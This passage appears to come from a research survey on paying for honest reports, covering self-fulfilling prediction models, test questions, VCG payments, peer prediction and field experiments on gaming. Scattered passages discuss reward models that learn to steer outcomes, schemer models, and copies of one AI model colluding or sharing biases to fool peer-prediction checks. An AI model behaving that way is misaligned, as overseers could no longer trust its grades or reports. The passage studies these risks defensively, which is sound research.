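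*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that using a medical prediction model can harm patients even when its predictions agree well with later data. In the paper's example, a hospital used to give radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and now gives it only to those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are expected to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best.

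In an invented example, half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without it. Of the other patients, 60% survive either way. Doctors often judge such a model by the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. That figure rises from 60% to 71% after the hospital adopts the model, because the model predicts low survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and the hospital then withholds their treatment, which widens the gap in survival between the two groups.

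A calibration check, which tests whether events occur as often as predicted, would catch this case, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But if the hospital retrains the model, it will predict 20%, the policy will stay the same, and the new data will match the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions.

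The proof covers a treatment that patients either get or don't, and a model with one yes-or-no feature. Extending it to AI oversight is an analogy, though a close one in some cases. For instance, if a safety grader decides which outputs people examine, the outputs it passes will have few recorded problems partly because people didn't check them.

Hudson applies this to AI training. A developer might want a reward model to predict the results of many possible actions when only one can be tried. A reward model that had learned to steer would push the model it trains to propose actions with predictable results instead of good ones. The only experiments supporting this argument are the simulations with eight actions. Ordinary training on past records does not reward steering, but Hudson lists ways it could still arise, such as a model searching for the prediction with the best expected score,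 or competition favouring models that score well after deployment.

Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have an AI predict a world that its forecast cannot influence. A developer could approximate this for a grader by hiding its verdict from reviewers on a random share of answers and scoring the grader only on those. The developer could take this precaution without knowing whether the grader steers outcomes. It would remove the verdict's influence on the reviewers, but earlier verdicts would still affect the model that wrote the answers.

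## Theorems on paying for honest reports

Strategyproof RLHF without payments can guarantee only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare when there are $k$ labellers. Payments give the learner more options, but how well these work depends on how many of the reports the learner can check and on what the reporter wants besides the money.

### Test questions and audits

Firms that buy annotations often mix in some questions with known answers and pay a bonus to annotators who get enough of them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses such bonuses for preference data. In their model, the annotator decides how much care to take, and the firm sees only the answers to $n$ test questions.

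Suppose there are 20 test questions, the pass mark is 16, and a careful annotator gets each question right 95% of the time. Careful annotators pass 99.7% of the time and coin-flippers 0.6%, but an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the questions still passes 86% of the time. Because annotators can be slightly careless, the firm needs many more test questions than it would if it only had to tell careful annotators from coin-flippers. With a pass mark, the firm's loss from not observing effort shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, so going from 100 test questions to 10,000 reduces it about 14-fold. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) proves that pay which rises steadily with measured quality does better. The loss shrinks like $1/n$, or 100-fold for the same increase in questions, and no contract makes it shrink faster.

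*Golden Questions* concludes that test questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In an experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, test questions like these revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks did.

Both papers are about annotators who make little effort. The annotator with shares in a shoe company could pass these tests and stay biased, because she favours her brand only when two answers are close, and in the test questions they aren't. *How Humans Help LLMs* also proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, but someone who always favours the same brand is consistent. To catch her, the firm would need test questions about shoes where her brand's answer is slightly worse, and it would have to be sure that the answer is worse.

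A firm without test questions can try to estimate workers' reliability from the comparisons themselves. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give each worker a number that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. The number is 1 for a good worker, 0 for one who picks at random and −1 for one who tends to pick the worse answer. Their algorithm estimates these numbers together with the answers' scores, and it performed well in experiments with many spammers. However, each worker gets one number for all subjects, so someone who is honest about everything except shoes looks reliable. Reversing the sign of every worker's number and every answer's score also leaves the fit unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't show whether the honest workers are the majority.

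Audits are an alternative when people make claims about themselves. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), the learner audits high claims more often than low ones and penalises false claims. In a simple version, a claim of $c$ earns $c$, and anyone caught lying gets nothing and pays a fine $F$. Someone with no competence then gains nothing by claiming $c$ if the chance of an audit is at least $c/(c+F)$. The learner must audit half of all claims of 1 if the fine is 1, but only a tenth if the fine is 9. If a successful claim also brings an outside benefit, such as a job, the learner must audit more often or raise the fine.

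### Paying with influence

A learner can also reward accuracy with influence over later decisions. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, labellers state the probability that customers will prefer one answer to another. Once the learner knows which answer customers preferred, it multiplies each labeller's weight by

$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{squared error})$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and a labeller believes the probability is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, which multiplies the weight by 0.895 on average. Exaggerating to 1 gives an expected error of 0.30 and an average factor of 0.85. After 20 such rounds, the honest labeller's expected weight is 2.8 times the exaggerator's.

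The paper proves that honesty maximises a labeller's expected weight, and that over $T$ rounds the weighted average's total error exceeds the best labeller's by at most order $\sqrt{T}$. The excess per round therefore shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. A plain average or a median doesn't guarantee this. The median isn't strategyproof in this model, because labellers want the learner to choose their own report and don't care how close the result is to their ideal.

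The theorem covers labellers who want as much total weight as possible. Someone with a stake in one subject could report accurately on everything else for months, then use the accumulated weight on that subject. In the last round, a labeller has no future weight to lose. The method also requires knowing what customers really preferred, which is hard to find out when they rely on the chatbot because they can't judge for themselves.

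### Charging reporters for their influence

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a payment rule, now called VCG, under which each reporter pays an amount equal to the value that the others lose because of their report. Suppose three departments share a chatbot that can be direct or cautious. Sales values the direct version at 40 and Support values it at 30, while Legal values the cautious one at 60. The direct version wins because its total value is 70, compared with 60 for the cautious one.

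Without Sales, the cautious version would have won by 60 to 30. Including Sales therefore leaves the other two departments worse off by 30 in total, so Sales pays 30. By the same reasoning, Support pays 20. Legal pays nothing because its report didn't change the result. Legal could win by claiming a value of 80, but it would then pay 70, the amount the other two would lose, for a result worth 60 to it. Sales can't reduce its charge without losing the direct version, because the charge depends only on what the others report. Every department therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do.

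*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and training maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without payments, a group that places some value on every answer, but doesn't value them all equally, can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least. The VCG rule charges each group the highest total reward the others could have had without it, minus the total they get with it, after subtracting the penalty from both totals. With this charge, honest reporting is every group's best strategy, and it stays close to the best when the reports contain small errors.

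Most people can't put a value on every possible answer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) computes the payments from comparisons instead. In its application, households say which of two changes to their electricity use they would prefer, and a planner estimates their costs with the Bradley-Terry formula. With high probability, the most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of comparisons it makes, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain. The algorithm allocates resources and doesn't train language models, but its reports have the same form as preference data.

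Unlike a bonus for test questions, VCG addresses a stake in the trained model. If the shareholder would gain $1,000 from a chatbot that recommends her brand, she can do no better than report $1,000. But VCG counts her profit like any other benefit, so the chatbot recommends her brand if her gain exceeds the other reporters' combined loss, and the learner never finds out which shoe is better. The people who will follow the advice aren't reporters, so their losses don't count.

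VCG also fails when reporters collude. If Sales and Support both claim a value of 1,000, either claim alone is enough to outvote Legal. Removing one of the claims would not change the result, so neither department pays anything.

### Paying for agreement with other reporters

A learner that can't check any answers can still compare reporters with one another. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's, and called the method peer prediction. It works because a rater's own experience is evidence of what other raters experienced.

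In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) give the example of Alice, who hires a plumber and then reviews him. She thinks there is an 80% chance he is a good plumber. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. If he does good work for her, she expects another client to get good work with probability 87%, compared with 39% if he does bad work. A website pays her $1.54 if she and another client both leave good reviews, $2.62 if both leave bad ones, and nothing if their reviews differ.

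| Alice's experience | Expected pay for a good review | Expected pay for a bad review |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Honesty pays $1 more in both cases if the other client is honest. This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing strategy alone. But there is also an equilibrium in which all clients write bad reviews regardless of the work, and they earn $2.62 each, while honest clients earn $1.40 on average. The website must also know all the probabilities to set the payments.

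Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids the second problem by asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone will answer. The score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of users say that a chatbot has pressured them to buy something, and the average prediction was 20%. A "yes" then scores $\ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41$ and a "no" scores $\ln(0.7/0.8) = -0.13$, although "no" is the more common answer. People who have had an experience tend to think it more common than others do, so they expect their own answer to be more common than the average prediction. Truthful answers therefore maximise the expected score, even for people who know that they are in the minority. However, everyone has to make predictions as well as answer the question.

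Later methods ask only for answers but use many items. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) credits Dasgupta and Ghosh with the first of these. In their method, the learner pays two readers for agreeing about the same item and deducts for the agreement expected by chance, which it measures by comparing the readers' reports on different items.

Suppose four in five items are fine and the rest are defective, and two honest readers are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. Their reports on the same item match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Each says "fine" 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, so their reports on two unrelated items match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time.

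| What both readers do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on unrelated items | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |
| Always say "fine" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reverse every verdict | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |

*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains such payments as estimates of mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. Readers can't increase it by distorting what they saw. But reversing every verdict preserves all the information, so the payment in the last row of the table is the same as for honest reports. A few test questions would expose readers who reversed their verdicts.

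### Comparisons and rankings

These methods assume that the items are interchangeable before anyone looks at them. Comparisons, the usual reports in RLHF, break this assumption because they are linked. If answer A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment on these links in *Carrot and Stick*. Suppose a rater says that A is better than B. The learner finds one rater who compared a third item, C, with B and another who compared C with A. If A is good and B is bad, C should tend to beat B and lose to A. The first rater earns 2 if the other two raters report both of these results, −2 if they report the opposite of both, and 0 otherwise.

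For example, suppose every ranking of the three answers is equally likely at first, and raters are right 90% of the time when they compare the best answer with the worst and 80% of the time for the other two pairs. A rater who prefers A and reports A expects to earn 0.4, while one who prefers A but reports B expects to lose 0.4. If all raters pick the first answer they see, the bonus and the penalty cancel and everyone gets 0.

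Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium and pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except reversing every answer, which pays the same. The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley-Terry formula satisfies this. The proof also assumes that all raters share the same underlying tastes and disagree only because of noise. Chen, Feng and Yu also used real data about sushi and music preferences, which didn't fully meet the assumptions, and found that honesty still generally paid better than the lies they tested.

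*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to full rankings with a simpler rule. A rater gains a point for each pair of items that another rater puts in the same order, and loses a point for each pair the other rater puts in the opposite order. The rule allows some raters to be noisier than others. It doesn't need to subtract chance agreement, because both orders of a pair are equally likely before anyone reads the answers.

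This rule also protects against a problem with bonuses. Most peer-prediction theorems concern average pay, but an annotator may care more about reaching the score needed to be rehired. *Spot Check Equivalence* notes that if only the top scorer gets a prize, people may misreport to make their scores more variable. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) found that no existing method naturally prevents this without strong assumptions, and proposed one that does for yes-or-no reports. The 2026 rule does so for rankings: if the others are honest, an honest rater is at least as likely to reach any given score as a dishonest one.

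If all raters submit the same fixed ranking, however, they earn at least as much as they would by being honest. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that a rule like "always pick the first one" leads different raters to different answers. They prove that honesty then pays at least as much as any other strategy based on what raters privately observe about quality. But raters could still agree to favour features that shuffling doesn't hide, such as greater length or the mention of a certain brand.

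In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose another peer-agreement method for RLHF. It is meant to reward effort as well as honesty, but they had not yet proved that it does.

### When the reporter wants more than the payment

All of these peer-prediction theorems assume that the payment is the only thing the reporter wants. Suppose someone also gains $g$ from a false report. If honesty raises the expected payment by a margin $m$, and the learner multiplies all payments by $s$, honesty remains the best choice only if

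$$s \times m > g$$

In the two-reader example, a reader who sees a defect expects 0.39 for reporting it and −0.39 for saying "fine", so $m = 0.79$. If the seller offers $5 for each defect the reader hides, $s$ must be more than $6.35.

A competitor who wants the reader to call good items defective is harder to outbid. Since most items are fine, seeing one more good item changes the reader's expectations only slightly, so $m$ is only 0.28. Outbidding the same $5 bribe then takes an $s$ of about $18. At that scale, the learner pays an average of $3.70 for each honest report, and it must pay every reader at this rate because it doesn't know who has taken a bribe.

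Jurca and Faltings build such a margin into their payments. In the plumber example, each dollar of margin costs $1.40 per review, so protecting against a $20 kickback would cost about $28 per review.

The shareholder may gain little from a single click, because it is one among thousands. If so, a modest payment could keep her honest. The gain per report is much larger when one reporter supplies most of the evidence, as when a single AI model grades all the training data or a developer assesses its own product.

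A learner that knows what the stake is can cancel it out directly. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The hall's owner is related to the forecaster. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the forecaster faces a squared-error penalty, and moving the ceremony is worth 0.1 to the forecaster. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is $p$, reporting just over 50% raises the expected penalty by $(0.5-p)^2$. Doing so is worthwhile for any $p$ between 18% and 50%. If the mayor adds 0.1 to the forecaster's pay whenever the ceremony stays in the park, the forecaster no longer cares where it takes place and has no reason to lie.

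If the mayor's estimate of the stake could be wrong by 0.05, a forecaster whose belief is within 22 percentage points of the threshold may still lie. A penalty 20 times as large narrows that range to 5 points. Boutilier proves general bounds of this kind and shows that the penalty must be steep only near the thresholds where the decision changes. But this approach pays people for having a conflict of interest, which gives them a reason to exaggerate or acquire one.

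Neither remedy works well for a schemer, a model that pursues reward only as a means to some further goal, because the learner cannot reliably work out $g$.

### Coordination and shared errors

Whether payments can deter collusion depends on what the colluders are able to do. Jurca and Faltings analyse several cases for yes-or-no reports:

| What the colluders can do | What payments can achieve |
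|---|---|
| All agree in advance to use the same strategy | Honesty can be the only such equilibrium, with at least four reporters |
| All agree in advance, and can each use a different strategy | Dishonest equilibria always exist, but honesty can pay better |
| All share what they saw before reporting | No payment makes honesty strictly best |
| All collude and share their earnings | Nothing prevents it |

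In the first case, the solution is to pay reporters when all but one of the others agree with them, and not when everyone agrees. Even good products and services occasionally fail, so honest reporters sometimes earn this payment (a little under a quarter of the time in the plumber example with four reporters), while colluders who always say the same thing earn nothing. If one of four reporters is honest and the other three can't share their earnings, a version of this rule makes honesty the only equilibrium for those three.

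Copies of one AI model may be closer to the bottom of the table than human raters are. They could settle on the same strategy without communicating, since each can predict the others' choices by working out what it would do itself. If training rewards them jointly, they in effect share their earnings.

Reporters can also agree on the wrong thing without planning to. Suppose half of the items are long, length is unrelated to quality, and both readers can judge length perfectly. If both call the long items "fine" and the short ones "defective", they agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated pairs. Each earns 0.5, more than twice the 0.205 they would earn by being honest. If only one reader switches to honest reporting, that reader earns 0, because the other's reports are unrelated to quality.

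*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that when reporters can see more than one thing about an item, no peer-prediction method can ensure in every setting that everyone prefers the honest equilibrium. It also proves that combining peer prediction with spot checks can work less well than using spot checks alone.

Suppose the learner in the example with long items checks some items itself. It pays readers for agreeing with the truth on those items, again minus chance agreement, and uses peer prediction on the rest. An honest reader earns 0.256 per checked item, and a reader who judges by length earns 0. The learner would have to check about two-thirds of all items to make one reader stop judging by length while the other continues. If it instead pays a flat fee for unchecked items, even occasional checks make honest reading the better choice, provided the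 reward for passing them makes up for the effort of reading.

Researchers already use peer prediction to train and grade language models. If the models share a bias, the payments can reward them for it, and their close agreement will make the reports look more reliable than they are. Models from one family are especially likely to share errors because they learn from similar data. Using models from different developers may not solve this, since Parikh found that models from every major developer have similar brand preferences.

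## Field experiments and records of people who gain from a misreport

Most of the theorems above assume that reporters work out which report serves them best and then give it. Real people may misunderstand the learner's rule or dislike lying. Economists have tested what people report when money depends on it, and official records show what people have reported outside experiments.

### Paying phone users to look rich

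Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide how much to lend from data about how the applicant uses their phone. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, imitated such an app to test whether a learner can plan for gaming, as the strategic classification model recommends. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so their app paid people for appearing to be a certain type of person. The experiment had three parts:

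1. In control weeks, participants got a flat payment and used their phones as usual.
2. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Chance decided whether a standard or a robust rule made the guess, and whether participants saw its formula.

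The robust rule relies on a simple model of gaming. If a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by $\Delta$ costs a person $\frac{1}{2}c\Delta^2$, the person's best choice is $\Delta = \beta/c$. With money measured in cents, the estimated $c$ was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. An extra cent per text should therefore produce about 29 more texts a week, but an extra cent per call only two more calls. For adding a second to one's average call length, $c$ was over three million.

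A standard method picks the weights that best fit the behaviour in the control weeks. The robust method picks the weights that would fit best after everyone had responded to them:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\big(x_{ik} + \beta_k/c_{ik}\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ should get, and $x_{ik}$ is how much they would do behaviour $k$ without a reward. If everyone found gaming equally hard, they would all change their behaviour by the same amount, and the learner could subtract that shift through $\alpha$. Gaming does harm because some people shift more than others. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as those at the 10th.

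Suppose $c$ is 1 for one person and 0.5 for another. A weight of 1 raises their payments by 1 and 2 respectively. After the learner subtracts the average of 1.5, each payment is wrong by 0.5. Halving the weight raises their payments by 0.25 and 0.5, and the error left after subtracting the average falls to 0.125. Reducing the weight on an easily changed behaviour can therefore remove most of the error while keeping some of the information.

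The standard rule for spotting high earners deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, which should make people send 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.11 cents, which should make them send 3 fewer. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to change.

The researchers measured how far payments were from what each person should have received. Over eight targets, including income and intelligence, the typical errors (root mean squared, in dollars) were:

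| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reward for gaming | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Model's prediction if participants see the formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual result with the formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual result with the formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Showing people the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule when revealing the formula would limit the increase to 9.3%, from 3.78 to 4.13. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported 8% instead of 9.3%, using three targets and far fewer observations.

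When participants could see the formula, the robust rule's advantage was statistically significant for the eight targets together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone. Neither rule identified high earners well, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. The researchers held focus groups to find the best ways of changing each behaviour and discussed such methods with everyone who enrolled, to imitate what people would learn over time. Without this coaching, participants might have gamed the rules less.

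A learner without the budget for such an experiment could ask people to guess the costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations in an appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), a rule built on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income. It achieved none for intelligence, where there was little to gain. Rough knowledge of costs may therefore be enough when some behaviours are hundreds of times easier to change than others.

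### Students under two regression rules

*Strategic behavior in regressions* (Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz, 2012; published in a journal in 2015) describes an experiment with 96 students in Valencia. To misreport, the students only had to state a false number, while the Kenyans had to change how they used their phones. The students took part in groups of eight for 48 rounds. In each round, every student had a publicly known income between 2 and 16 and a private "contribution", equal to the income plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The students reported their contributions, and a computer fitted a line to the reports. Each student then earned 5 units minus the distance between the line's prediction for them and their true contribution.

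Half the groups used least squares, which rewards exaggeration. The others used the resistant line, a strategyproof rule. It joins the points of the three students with the lowest incomes to those of the three with the highest, and picks a line by taking medians of the resulting slopes.

| Average result | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 |
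| Slope of the line (true value 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Intercept (true value 0) | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

If everyone had been honest, least squares, the more accurate rule, would have paid about 3.6 a round, more than either group earned. The strategyproof rule paid less than that, as the theorems predict, but the students lost more by misreporting under least squares.

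Each rule had only six groups, but the difference in misreporting is too large to attribute to chance (one-sided p = 0.004). The difference may overstate how readily people discover that they can gain by lying, because the instructions for least squares included an example in which someone raised their earnings from 0.7 to 3.9 by misreporting.

Students also misreported when they couldn't gain by it. Under the resistant line, the reports of the two students with middle incomes had no effect on the line, yet they were wrong by 1.3 on average. Some students probably didn't understand the rule, or were experimenting. A strategyproof rule removes the reward for lying, but people who don't realize this may still misreport.

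### Auditors in Gujarat

Researchers created the stake in both of these experiments, but pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat already had one. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor who reported violations risked losing clients. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably made up readings without measuring anything.

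Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of them:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
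- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, which looked more believable than a very clean result. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

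About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, presumably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for large violations and would now hear about them. Honest reporting changed the pollution that the auditors were measuring, just as a deployed prediction can change the outcome it predicts, but here the regulator wanted the change.

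In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare reports by the same firm under the two systems, and they still found the effect. This makes it unlikely that the reform worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

The trial can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Pay for accuracy started a year after the rest, and Duflo and colleagues found evidence that it improved reporting further, but that comparison was not randomised. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors had faced repeat measurements but still had to win clients, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable. Without checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and still accepted bribes. A regulator who copied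 only the cheapest part would have little reason to expect an 80% reduction. When AI developers pay evaluators or give them access to models, the evaluators depend on them much as Gujarat's auditors depended on their clients.

### Authors who rank their own papers

A scientific conference can't measure a paper's quality the way Gujarat's regulator could remeasure a chimney's emissions. Authors know a lot about the quality of their papers, but they want them accepted. In 2021 the statistician Weijie Su proposed the isotonic mechanism, in which the conference asks authors with several submissions only to rank them. It then adjusts the review scores to be consistent with the ranking, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

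Suppose reviewers give papers A, B and C scores of 6, 7 and 3, and their author ranks them in the order A, B, C. B scored higher than A despite being ranked below it, so the mechanism replaces both scores with their average, 6.5, and leaves C at 3. The total stays at 16 whatever ranking the author gives, so an author can't raise the scores of all their papers at once.

Su proved that authors get their highest expected payoff from an honest ranking if they know the true order, the errors in the reviews follow the same pattern for every paper, and the payoff is a sum of convex functions of the adjusted scores. Convex means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. False rankings tend to pull scores together, and an author with a convex payoff does better when they are spread out. Suppose reviewers correctly give two papers 8 and 4. An honest ranking leaves the scores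 unchanged, and a reversed one changes both to 6. If the value of a paper to its author is the square of its score, the author gets 64 + 16 = 80 from the honest ranking and 36 + 36 = 72 from the reversed one.

But the condition can fail in an ordinary case, such as when the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6 and the author cares only about the number of acceptances. The author then gets one paper accepted by being honest, but can get both accepted by lying. The mechanism is safer when higher scores bring growing rewards, such as prizes, than when authors are trying to get a weak paper above a fixed cutoff.

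The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) collected such rankings in 2023. Buxin Su and colleagues analysed 1,342 of them, covering 2,592 submissions, and found that the adjusted scores estimated the average score a paper would get from many reviewers more accurately than the raw scores did. The rankings did not affect which papers the conference accepted, so authors had no reason to lie. The data show that authors have useful knowledge about their papers, but don't test whether they would share it honestly if acceptance depended on their rankings. The researchers recommended cautious uses, such as helping to choose papers for awards and deciding which papers need an extra reviewer.

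### Scores that pile up at a cut-off

Records of real programmes can reveal misreporting that nobody would admit to a researcher. Colombia uses a household poverty score to decide who qualifies for social programmes. If officials record scores honestly, the number of households should change smoothly from one score to the next. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that, once local officials had the scoring formula, far more households scored just on the eligible side of the cut-off than just beyond it.

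According to Björkegren and colleagues, who cite Camacho and Conover's 2011 study, the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of families who hid possessions or borrowed children to appear poorer. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some politicians also had a stake and used eligibility to win votes.

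Teachers in New York used to grade the Regents, the state's school-leaving exams, at their own students' schools. Thomas Dee and colleagues found too few scores just below the pass marks and too many just above them. They estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs. The pattern disappeared after the state stopped schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed and New York City moved grading out of students' own schools. Its disappearance rules out an innocent explanation, such as students working just hard enough to pass.

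Bonuses for teachers and pressure on schools did not explain the inflated scores. Teachers seemed instead to share a habit of helping students who had just missed the cutoff. A learner who searched only for reporters with a financial interest would have overlooked these teachers. Paying them for accuracy might not have changed much either, but having someone who didn't know the students grade the papers greatly reduced the inflation.

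Records also capture rare people who are unlikely to appear in a trial. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out an African phone lender's decision rule, then took $30,000 in a day. Their own participants could earn at most about $10 a week, too little to justify that kind of effort. A trial shows how much the average person games a rule, but a lender's losses may depend mostly on a few people like this fraudster.

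Records lack a comparison in which only the stake or the rule differs. The jump in Colombia coincided with the release of the formula, but nobody chose at random which officials received it. A cluster of scores at a cut-off also shows roughly how many scores are false, but not which ones.

### How closely people follow the theory

When the Kenyan participants could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded. When they knew only the target, 39% were, which is worse than guessing. For instance, people trying to look like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, although the formula rewarded the opposite. Many of these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that people respond to the formula when they can see it and often misjudge what it rewards when they can't.

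People also responded less harmfully than the model predicted. Once they saw the formula, the standard rule's error rose by $0.86, compared with a predicted rise of about $4.10. The robust rule's error was close to the prediction. The model was therefore more useful for finding a rule that would hold up than for predicting how much the standard rule's error would rise.

The misreports of the students in Valencia can be compared with the best strategy against honest opponents. Under least squares, the report of a student with an income of 10 had a weight of only 13% in that student's own prediction, so raising the prediction by 1 would take an overstatement of more than 7 if the other students were honest. Given the limits on reports, the best strategy for these students was to misreport by 6.7 on average, but they misreported by only 2.5. Students with an income of 16 had more weight and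 needed to misreport by only about 2.1, but they misreported by 4.2. They may have been making up for the other students' lies, which flattened the line and lowered its predictions for high incomes.

None of these studies measures how many people stayed honest when they could have gained by lying. Björkegren and colleagues note that in Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census that could affect eligibility for aid reduced reported ownership by 16% in a later survey, so about five in six of those who would have reported a television still did. In a common laboratory test, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch an individual liar, yet participants on average claim much less than they could. Relying on this restraint is risky, however, because the market in Gujarat favoured auditors who lacked it.

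Partial honesty creates a problem for rules designed for people who are all strategic. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Meena Jagadeesan, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt point to the noisy responses in Kenya and show that the standard model's stable solutions depend on every subject being perfectly strategic. They also show that the model's optimal rules can place a heavy burden on people when that assumption is wrong.

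The earlier passing-score example shows how this can happen. Raising the bar from 60 to 70 removes all errors if every subject will add up to 10 points to pass. If only a third will, a bar of 60 wrongly admits 3.3% of all subjects, while a bar of 70 wrongly rejects 6.7%, all of them qualified people who didn't add points. In this example, raising the bar reduces errors only if more than half of the subjects will add points to pass.

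## Experiments on language models as graders with something at stake

The people in the field experiments had money at stake. Experimenters can't pay a language model in the same way, so they tell an LLM judge the consequences of its verdict, or who wrote the text, and check whether this changes how it grades the same text.

### Verdicts that decide another model's fate

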